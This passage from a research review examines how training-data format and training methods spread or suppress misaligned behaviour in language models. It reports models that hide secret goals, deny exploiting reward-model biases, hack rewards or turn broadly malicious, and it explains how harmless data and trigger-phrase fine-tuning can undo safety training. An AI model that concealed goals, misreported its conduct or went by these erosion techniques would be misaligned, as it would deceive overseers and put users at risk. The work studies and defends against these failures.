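SFT can also teach a model to report on itself. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the assistant answered a factual question, correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant answered truthfully. Both of the assistant's turns counted towards the loss.

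The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and used the system prompt to instruct it to keep the goal confidential. The original model never admitted to having a secret goal, while the trained model nearly always did and almost never made a false admission, for an F1 score of 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. It still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before training.

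This is a striking amount of generalisation from simple factual questions, but the secret was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. That is easier than reporting a goal it had acquired in training.

The method also damages the model's answers, because it trains the model to say something false in half of the first turns. In *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested a model trained with a similar version on questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, and it got 48% of them wrong. They also report that the method stops working if the false answers are left out of training.

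The researchers also tried training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made, which reduced the error rate to 11%, but the honesty carried over much less well. In one test, a system prompt told the model to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. The rate of true confessions minus the rate of false ones was 48 points after training on invented mistakes, but 5 points after training on the model's own, no better than without training. The researchers could not establish why. They suspected that the model believed its own mistakes, but using mistakes that it held about five times as strongly made little difference. All these results come from GPT-4.1, mostly from single runs.

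### Keeping the report away from the answer

Confession training rewards only the report, but the same weights produce both the report and the answer, so training can still change the answer. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Split Personality Training* by putting the reviewer in a LoRA adapter, a set of added weights that software can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers. Software then turns it on, adds an instruction to review the answer, and removes the review before the conversation continues.

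They tested this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One bias favoured mentioning countries' populations. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting a bias. With it, the reviewer detected 96.6% of the affected responses and cleared 95.3% of the others.

An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B that read the same responses flagged 46.1% of the affected ones, so detecting them did not always require inside knowledge. Its lack of training as a reviewer could explain part of the remaining gap. The written reviews are stronger evidence of inside knowledge, because the reviewer sometimes named the exact bias, such as the one about country populations, even though none of its training examples contained these biases.

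In the most accurate version, the adapter is also on while the model rereads the conversation, so the review is based on slightly different internal states than the ones that produced the answer. Switching the adapter on only for the review avoids this and saves computation, but it lowered overall accuracy from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%, depending on the training data.

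## How data format affects the spread of bad behaviour

In emergent misalignment, bad behaviour spreads from a narrow set of training examples to unrelated questions. How far it spreads seems to depend partly on the format of those examples.

### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for some simple Python code and gets code with a security hole that the response never mentions. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work, Evans (2025) quotes a reply saying that AIs are superior and should enslave humans.

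Secure code in the same layout had no such effect, so the layout alone does not cause the problem. Insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose did not have this effect either, at least on the plain questions. The affected model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in the ordinary test and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task. Base models replied to the plain questions with code, so the researchers could test them only with a coding-style prompt. With that prompt, base models were more misaligned than chat models.

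In another experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a model on the lists without the instruction. The lists contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers when the test question had a format similar to the training data, for instance when the model had to answer with a sequence of words. Dubiński and colleagues count this as an early case of conditional misalignment.

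Evans suggests why the effect is general but stronger near the training format. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-behaved one to write insecure code, so each step of training on such code makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only on coding tasks would fit the examples just as well, but every example shows bad behaviour, so the model isn't trained to stay well behaved elsewhere.

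### Rewriting advice as code and code as advice

Training on later datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice spread misalignment more effectively than training on insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% in earlier work. The advice datasets are also closer to the test in format, since in both a person asks a question in ordinary language.

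To test whether this similarity mattered, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) rewrote three datasets in another format while trying to keep the content the same.

| Dataset | Original format | Rewritten format |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | A user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation and gets a wrong answer. | A coding task about the same question, with fields for exercise and supplements. |
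| Odd tastes in art and music | A user asks what music the assistant likes, and it names out-of-tune recorder solos. | A user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and it returns the same answer. |
| Insecure code | A user supplies an unfinished program, and the assistant completes it with a flawed check on web addresses. | A user asks for a simple way to check web addresses, and the assistant recommends the flawed check. |

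The misalignment rate on the original eight questions fell for every model and dataset tested, by an average of 52.5%. At that average, a 10% rate would drop to about 5%.

Li and colleagues write in their introduction that the advice format causes more misalignment than the code format, but their detailed results show the rate falling both when advice became code and when code became advice. If the advice format simply caused more misalignment, changing code to advice should have raised the rate. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that bad behaviour spreads less when the examples are moved out of their original format.

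Part of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. In the advice version of the insecure example, the assistant mentions the flaw and calls fixing it "unnecessary fussiness". The original response hid the flaw, which was presumably part of what made it malicious. Rewriting each dataset within its own format would show how much of the effect is lost through rewriting alone.

The test may also miss some of the bad behaviour. Models trained on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which a grader is unlikely to count as misaligned. A model trained on bad medical advice in code form might also be much more misaligned on questions that look like coding tasks, as GPT-4o was. In that case, the rewrite would have changed where the misalignment appears as well as how much there is.

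### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation: a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble the ones it trained on. They measure resemblance with the model's internal activity before the bad training. For a test prompt x, the distance is

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

where h(x) is the activity in a middle layer at the prompt's last token, written as a long list of numbers, and c is the average of the same measurement over the training prompts. If the two lists point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the distance is 0.

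They tested this on 822 real user prompts, chosen because a model told to be evil had answered them harmfully. GPT-5.4 scored each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's average score with its distance. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, so closer prompts tended to get more evil answers. Before the bad training, the same models' average correlation was only −0.07.

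The pattern is strong, but the figure makes it look somewhat stronger than it is. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the best correlation for each model, although many other layers showed the same trend. For the advice datasets, the closest prompts were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer. Open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code.

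Distance also doesn't predict the effect of small changes in wording. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of a test question, the question's average evil score varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. In the three models they checked, this score's correlation with distance was between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the misaligned models' scores on other prompts predicted these changes better, but finding it requires training the misaligned model first.

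Other studies support the general idea. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), models trained on bad tutoring were more misaligned on tutoring prompts than models trained on bad critiques. In experiments that included a model trained on risky financial advice, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the standard test questions almost always drew the most misaligned answers in their plain format. These results don't separate the effect of format from that of subject matter, because two prompts can be similar in either.

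Researchers can compare datasets more directly by estimating the "misalignment direction" a model learns from each one, using the average difference in the model's internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers. Li and colleagues found that these directions were nearly the same only among datasets with similar formats, whereas earlier work had found them nearly the same whatever the bad data. In the table, 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are unrelated.

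| Model | Training datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

In the Qwen results, which are the most informative, medical advice was more similar to a conversation about music than to the same medical advice written as code. The similarity between the two medical versions was still 0.46, well above zero, so the shared content had some effect.

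Li and colleagues also tried removing these directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. It is unclear why removing a nearly unrelated direction made the model so much more misaligned. Removing a random direction would show whether the increase depends on which direction is removed.

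### The case for a shared character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. When the model is later fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, strengthening a malicious character makes those outputs more likely, which lowers the training loss. But the character has other bad habits too, so the model also misbehaves on unrelated questions.

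The researchers looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They identified features that became more active after training on bad data, then turned each one up or down. The most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

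The researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. The feature was also more active across data formats, both in models trained on insecure code and in models trained on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. In their main comparison, the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the usual test detected no misalignment.

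Results from reinforcement learning strengthen the case. The reasoning model o3-mini became broadly misaligned when it was rewarded for incorrect answers, even though it had no example answers whose layout it could copy. In its reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

Wang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in the insecure-code model, and training on a similar amount of good health advice left a misalignment rate of only 0.5%. If a single character is responsible for the misalignment, it makes sense that training on good behaviour in one area would suppress that character in others.

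A difference in format can make recovery from bad training look easier than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and then resisted the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round made the model misaligned again.

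This doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, which came from a different model and different data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also found that most kinds of good data brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it. But good health advice differs from insecure code in both format and conduct, so OpenAI's experiment cannot show which difference helped the model recover.

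### Where the two accounts disagree

If bad training only switched on a malicious character, that character should appear in answers to all sorts of questions, and the same bad content should have a similar effect in any format. If misalignment instead depended only on how much a question resembled the training data, it should fade as the resemblance decreased, and its internal cause could differ between models trained on different formats.

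Li and colleagues tested this by comparing fine-tuned models with models they had only told to be evil. They used four models and 2,000 user prompts. The correlation with distance averaged −0.75 after training on insecure code and −0.08 with an evil system prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

The correlation with the evil prompt varied widely around the average, from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma. For Olmo, the evil prompt gave the same pattern as fine-tuning (−0.65). The argument also has a gap, because a system prompt is an instruction to play the character on every question, whereas fine-tuning might make the character more likely to appear on some questions than on others. If so, a distance effect would reflect when the character appears and would not be evidence that there is no character.

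Misalignment fell when insecure code was rewritten as advice. If only the distance between the training and test formats mattered, it should have risen, because the rewrite should have moved the training data closer to the plain test questions. Distance also can't explain why insecure code causes misalignment and secure code in the same layout does not.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from secure and insecure training examples with the gradients from two misaligned models' own misaligned answers. A random insecure example matched the misaligned answers better than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model (chance would be 50%). So bad content can push a model towards unrelated bad answers even when the format stays the same, though the effect in Qwen was weak.

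The two accounts can both be true in a weaker form, in which the content of the examples strengthens a bad character and similarity to the training data affects how readily that character appears. This is close to Evans's explanation. OpenAI's results are consistent with it, because different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they produced the data, but they did not rewrite the same content in another format.

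The conflict over a shared internal cause is harder to resolve. OpenAI found one feature that mattered for both code and advice, while Li and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions. They used different models and methods, and an average difference between good and bad answers can also reflect topic and style. A useful experiment would measure the toxic persona feature in models trained on the same content in two formats. If the feature rose equally in both but appeared on different questions, that would support the combined account.

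### Harmless lists and sums that weaken refusals

Format can also affect safety when the training data contains nothing harmful. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for ordinary examples that made Llama-2-7B-Chat more willing to fulfil harmful requests. One of their methods gives each example z the score

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

where g(z) is the example's gradient, g_harm is the average gradient for harmful answers to a few harmful requests, and g_safe is the average for safe answers to the same requests. A high score means that training on z pushes the model towards the harmful answers and away from the safe ones. The other method picks examples whose internal representation is closest to that of harmful ones.

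The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples from two general datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that the model then fulfilled. Before fine-tuning, it fulfilled none.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
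| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%. Many of the harmless examples chosen were lists, bullet points or maths questions, possibly because harmful instructions often come as lists too. The gradient method used only the first ten tokens of each answer, where a recipe and a burglary plan can look much alike.

He and colleagues did not compare the same answers with and without bullet points, so they can't show that the layout caused the damage. They found that random maths examples were more harmful than random examples from general datasets, but maths examples differ in content as well as format. The model they tested is also old, and Qi and colleagues later showed that its safety training was shallow.

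More recent work uses this finding to clean training data. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they move the model's internal activity towards compliance. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples were safer on several tests than they had been before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3, an open dataset for training chat models, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most like those of unsafe answers. This reduced the success of an automated suffix attack by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' abilities.

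The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems and direct coding tasks. Only some of these are matters of format, so the pattern seems broader than lists and sums, and a trainer who just banned bullet points would miss much of it.

### Side effects of harmless formats

Harmless data can also teach a model to respond to the form of a question instead of its meaning. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such habits to the Tülu 3 training data. About 250 of its examples reject a false premise, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. When asked a question with the same form, the model trained on this data also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, although he did.

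In this case, the researchers tested the cause by training new models. Removing the rejections reduced the error, as did adding true questions in the same form with correct answers. Kim and Kim's keyword experiment showed a similar link between single words and refusals.

The format of a question can also suppress useful reasoning. Some Tülu 3 training examples ask the model to extract information from a passage, with headings such as "Context:" and a yes-or-no answer. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions under the same headings, without asking for short answers. The Tülu 3 model wrote 70% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed, so the drop probably wasn't caused by the rewritten questions being harder.

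Training on very short targets can have a similar effect on all of a model's writing. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. The targets were answers of a few words, in proportions that matched a survey. Afterwards, the model stopped about one in three short stories before the end and consistently gave the set-up of a joke without the punchline.

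Jo describes this as a loss of creative ability, but the model may mainly have learned to stop early, since every target ended after a few words and the training included the token that ends a response. The set-ups were more varied than the original model's jokes. Jo judged the writing by reading 100 responses to each prompt, so the result is suggestive. A larger model might behave differently.

A second dataset in the same study helps show the role of format. When the targets were single letters for multiple-choice opinion questions, the model's stories and jokes did not noticeably change, but it did worse on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. After the *Family Feud* training, it did better on those tests. In both cases, the damage appeared where the task most resembled the training format. But the two datasets also differ in subject matter, and Jo did not test the same questions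 with both kinds of answer.

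## Format compared with changes to the loss or the model

When training on a dataset gives a model bad habits, a trainer can rewrite the dataset's targets. Other options leave the targets unchanged and include changing the loss, adding temporary weights to the model, or mixing in other data. Few studies compare these options directly, and most that do examine fine-tuning that undoes safety training or causes emergent misalignment.

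### Limiting change in the first few tokens

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes a chat model's predictions most over the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that resists change at those positions:

L = −E[Σ_t (2/β_t) log σ(β_t log(p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_0(y_t | x, y_<t)))]

Here p_0 is the original chat model, p_θ is the model in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The ratio measures how much more likely the target token has become since training began, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint at position t. The gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by a weight:

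w_t = 2σ(−β_t log(p_θ / p_0))

The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the weight falls to about 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The model therefore almost stops learning the second to fifth tokens but continues to learn the rest of the response.

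Training on 100 harmful examples with the ordinary loss raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. With the constrained loss, the rate rose to 4.6%. However, the constrained runs also used a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. The runs in every column of the table used the warm-up, which makes the comparison fairer. The table also includes runs that started from the model Qi and colleagues had already trained on recovery examples. The first three rows are deliberate attacks, and the others are harmless tasks.

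| Later fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Recovery examples first | Constrained loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 89.4% | 51.5% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| A persona that always obeys | 44.8% | 37.0% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger phrase | 80.5% | 83.6% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Summaries of conversations | 3.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Database queries | 3.3% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
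| School maths | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The constrained loss protected the model against deliberate attacks much better than recovery examples did. On harmless data, most of the protection came from the warm-up. Ordinary training on summaries without it had raised the harmful rate to 23.4%, and adding the constrained loss to the warm-up made little further difference. Recovery examples protected the model better on harmless data and also interfered less with learning school maths. Accuracy was 41.2% with recovery examples and 37.4% with the constrained loss, compared with the usual 41.6%. Using both methods gave no consistent advantage.

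Concentrating the constraint on the early tokens was important. A β of 2 at every position kept the harmful rate at 0.5% after training on harmful answers, but maths accuracy fell to 2.1%. With a β of 0.1 at every position, the harmful rate was 86.2%.

A company can require the constrained loss when customers fine-tune its models through its own service, but people who have the weights can use the ordinary loss instead. Recovery training offers some protection in both cases because the company does it before anyone else fine-tunes the model, but that protection is weaker.

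### Defences during narrow fine-tuning

A company that offers fine-tuning also has to worry about emergent misalignment from a customer's data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several defences while training Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. One adds a KL penalty to the loss:

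L = L_SFT + λ D_KL

The penalty grows as the model's predictions on the training data move away from the original model's. Another defence, preventative steering, pushes the model's internal activity in an "evil" direction during training but not afterwards. Training on the data then tends to move the weights less in that direction, much as with an inoculation prompt.

The researchers also mixed in good examples equal to 5% of the training data. They either chose these at random or ranked them by the score

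s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)

where L_good is the original model's loss on the example's answer, L_bad is the average loss of several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally to the original model but not to the misaligned ones. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the trained model's ordinary answers less coherent, so a final version left out answers with words such as "sorry" near the start.

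The table gives averages over the four datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column measures how much the model learned the intended behaviour, which here is giving bad answers. A defence that stops only the spread of bad behaviour should leave that figure unchanged.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Bad answers on the trained subject |
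|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected good examples | 2.3% | 17.0% | 36.4% |
| Selected good examples, no refusals | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty and steering prevented most of the misalignment but also interfered with the intended learning. Mixing in good examples did not interfere with that learning. A penalty on changes in the model's overall internal activity had almost no effect on misalignment. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The results may also understate how well the inoculation prompt works, because the researchers used one generic prompt about being evil, and they report that it worked better in the 32-billion-parameter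 model.

The KL penalty and steering also impaired learning on some harmless tasks. On algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but training with the KL penalty reached at most 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, so it may mainly obstruct tasks that contradict what a model already knows. RL with steering lowered accuracy on school maths from 66.3% to 38.3%, while ordinary RL raised it to 90.7%. The steered model may have learned so little because in RL it has to write its own solutions while the steering distorts its activity. RL with good examples mixed in or with an inoculation prompt worked as well as ordinary RL.

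Kaczér and colleagues did not test constrained adapters. One such method, Safe LoRA, adjusts the added weights after training to fit a direction associated with alignment, but they studied only defences that work during training.

A more selective penalty may avoid some of the damage to learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that bad financial advice had misaligned. They picked 20 internal features that could cause misalignment in the original when pushed one way and reduce it in the copy when pushed the other way. For features that rise with misalignment, the loss is

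L = L_SFT + λ E[Σ_k max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²]

where z_k is the activity of feature k in the model in training and z_k⁰ is its activity in the original. The penalty is zero unless the feature becomes more active than it was. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed.

One setting of this penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six other kinds of bad training data. Performance on the training task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The six kinds included code with security flaws, so features found using advice data also mattered for code. This somewhat supports the idea that different bad datasets strengthen a shared character.

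Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their method balanced safety and learning better than KL penalties, steering or inoculation prompts. They did not compare it with mixing in good examples, which did best in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. Misalignment also returned when training continued for several more passes through the data, even under a strong penalty. The model seems to have used unpenalised features in the same layer, since also penalising a newly found set kept misalignment lower.

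Stopping training early may be a simpler remedy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers saved models every five steps during training on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases with misalignment, stopping early avoided it completely and kept at least 90% of the task performance. A penalty that merely slows learning could produce a similar benefit, but the two comparisons above did not include early stopping.

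### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt works best if it brings out the unwanted trait before training, and similar prompts can bring the trait back later. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, address both problems by moving the prompt's job into weights that the trainer can remove:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
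3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The model trains with W + A_bad + A_task, where W is the original weights and A_bad and A_task are adapters, but runs with W + A_task. Like an inoculation prompt, A_bad already makes the unwanted trait likely during training, so A_task has less to learn about it.

In one of nine setups, the real data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They trained the first adapter on 5,000 unrelated chat answers rewritten to be badly misaligned. In the setups where they made the comparison, adapters trained on unrelated data worked about as well as adapters trained on the same questions as the real data, so a trainer may be able to reuse one adapter for many tasks.

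The basic method suppressed unwanted traits strongly but lost more of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting did. Two variants with gates that learn when to weaken the first adapter kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. On average, the three versions offered better trade-offs than inoculation prompts, steering or KL penalties, but the uncertainty is too large to say by how much. An adapter with random weights gave no such benefit, so the benefit depends on what the first adapter has learned.

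The KL penalty did worst on average in Riché and colleagues' tests, although it worked well against misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' tests. The penalties differed, since Riché and colleagues computed theirs on neutral text instead of the training data. They also required the wanted trait to spread to new questions, which puts any method that limits all generalisation at a disadvantage.

Adapters have a clearer advantage when no prompt can bring out the trait. In one test, every training answer was in French written in a cipher that turns "oui" into "vcr". The researchers wanted the model to learn French without the cipher. Before training, the model could not use the cipher on request. With all three kinds of adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no plain French words. An inoculation prompt did not prevent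 it from learning the cipher.

The researchers then looked for leftover triggers in three setups. After inoculation prompting, misalignment returned with prompts that negated the original instruction, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. They found no new triggers with the basic adapter, a few weak ones with the first gated variant and clearer ones with the second. An automated search for harmful conversations found none in models trained with the basic adapter or the first variant, though Riché and colleagues call this search weak evidence. Still, a plausible reason for the difference is that a user can type something like an inoculation prompt but can't restore a deleted adapter.

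### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way to two versions of a request. In the output-level method, the trainer samples an answer y to a clean request x, then trains the model to give that answer to an altered request x′. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss for a set of altered requests as

L = −Σ log p(y | x′)

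This is ordinary SFT with a different pairing of inputs and targets. The trainer generates an answer to a clean request, then trains the model to give that answer when the request contains extra text, which is roughly the reverse of context distillation. For example, the clean request might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the altered request might add that the user thinks it is 14. The model should answer 7 to both. This training aims to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

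The internal version of consistency training changes the loss instead and uses no target text. It reduces the squared distance between the model's internal activity on the two requests, at the tokens they share. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the output-level method protected better against jailbreaks, while the internal method barely changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

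Later results suggest the better choice depends on the problem. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that output-level training left 78% of the original sycophancy bias on one test, while the internal method left 4%. Output-level training gave no average improvement on jailbreaks across five models, which conflicts with the 2025 result. A version that matches the model's attention patterns helped on average, but raised the success rate of attacks on one small Qwen model from 6% to 27%.

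Output-level training protected against prefilling much better than the internal method did. The attack raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points before output-level training and did not raise it afterwards, possibly because the training examples closely resemble recovery examples. The internal method barely helped Llama and made Gemma-3-27B more vulnerable.

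The same pattern appeared when users rejected Gemma's answers 20 times in a row. At the last turn, 62.4% of its responses to ordinary chat requests expressed strong distress. Output-level training reduced this to zero, while three internal methods raised it to between 84.8% and 89.6%. Gautam and colleagues point out that the clean request contains no earlier turns, so most of the long conversation has no counterpart there to match.

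Training on calm responses had the side effect of making the model more willing to adopt a harmful persona when facts about that person followed the question. The effect on jailbreaks is unclear because the paper reports 0.87 as the attack success rate in one place and as the refusal rate in another.

A model that already behaves badly may also learn to do so more consistently. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained faults into open models and then applied seven consistency methods. The table shows the average percentage-point change in each fault for the two methods described above. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

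| Fault | Output-level | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on a misleading cue | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The rise in sycophancy was statistically clear only for the internal method. Africa and Mani explain that the answers to clean requests can already be sycophantic, so training spreads sycophancy instead of removing it. This is plausible, but some of their clean requests contain no opinion for the model to agree with, so it is unclear how often the clean answers were sycophantic. The rise was also largely confined to base models. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama and hardly changed in the chat versions.

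The other five methods train a model on its own answers after some selection or revision, for instance by keeping the answer it is most confident in. Asking the model to refine its answers raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, while training on unselected answers left it almost unchanged, so selection and revision seem to cause part of the problem. StrongREJECT scores, which measure compliance with harmful requests, also rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. The new average is still low, but an increase this consistent is a good reason to repeat safety tests after this kind of training.

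### Judges that score and judges that write

Judge models, which assess other models' outputs, show what a change of architecture can do compared with a change of format. A scalar judge has a new output layer that turns the model's internal activity h into a single number, w · h, where w is a set of learned weights. A generative judge keeps the ordinary output layer and writes a verdict, sometimes after giving reasons r. Its score for an answer y to a request x can then be the probability of approval:

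score = p("Yes" | x, y, r)

In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained judges of this kind to check maths solutions step by step. These judges chose correct solutions more often than scalar judges did. Averaging scores from several samples of reasoning improved the results further but took more computation.

In the October 2026 task-format study, having the judge write its verdict as a word instead of using a new output layer improved accuracy by less than one point, so most of the gain with LoRA came from adding reasons. The content of the judge's training targets therefore seems to have mattered more than its output layer.

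### Combining methods

The strongest case for combining methods is inoculation prompting followed by output-level consistency training. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned three models on dangerous sports advice with an inoculation prompt. The models behaved well without the prompt, but restoring it made 29% to 40% of their answers misaligned. The researchers then sampled up to 200 of each model's answers without the prompt and trained the model to give the same answers with it.

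Misalignment under the restored prompt fell to almost zero. An equal amount of ordinary chat training helped much less, so the pairing of prompts and answers mattered. Paraphrased and indirect prompts also lost most of their effect, producing misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. With some other training data, a generic prompt asking for malice still produced misaligned answers. Gautam and colleagues tried other combinations, alternating different consistency methods or using them one after another, and saw no benefit.

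Several useful comparisons are missing. Qi and colleagues compare a change of format with a change of loss, but most of the other studies compare losses, prompts and added data while keeping the targets the same. None of them tests whether adding reasons to the targets would protect a model as well as a KL penalty or an inoculation adapter does. They also don't compare inoculation adapters with stratified inoculation, or with inoculation followed by consistency training, although all three are meant to reduce leftover triggers.

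The table lists the main options. "Use" means answering requests after training.

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Cost in use | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Harmful beginnings paired with refusals | Training targets and their context | None | Harmful fine-tuning can undo much of the protection |
| Reasoning before the answer | Targets with good reasoning | What the model writes first | Longer responses | Poor reasoning can mislead the answer |
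| Constrained loss | Control over later fine-tuning | How far early tokens can change | None | Some loss of maths learning |
| KL penalty | The original model during training | How far all predictions can change | None | Blocks some unfamiliar tasks |
| Penalty on selected features | A misaligned copy and a way to find features | A few internal features | None | Misalignment returns with long training |
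| Mixing in good examples | Suitable extra data | The training data | None | Random examples can leave answers incoherent |
| Inoculation prompt | A prompt that brings out the trait | The training input | None | Similar prompts can restore the trait |
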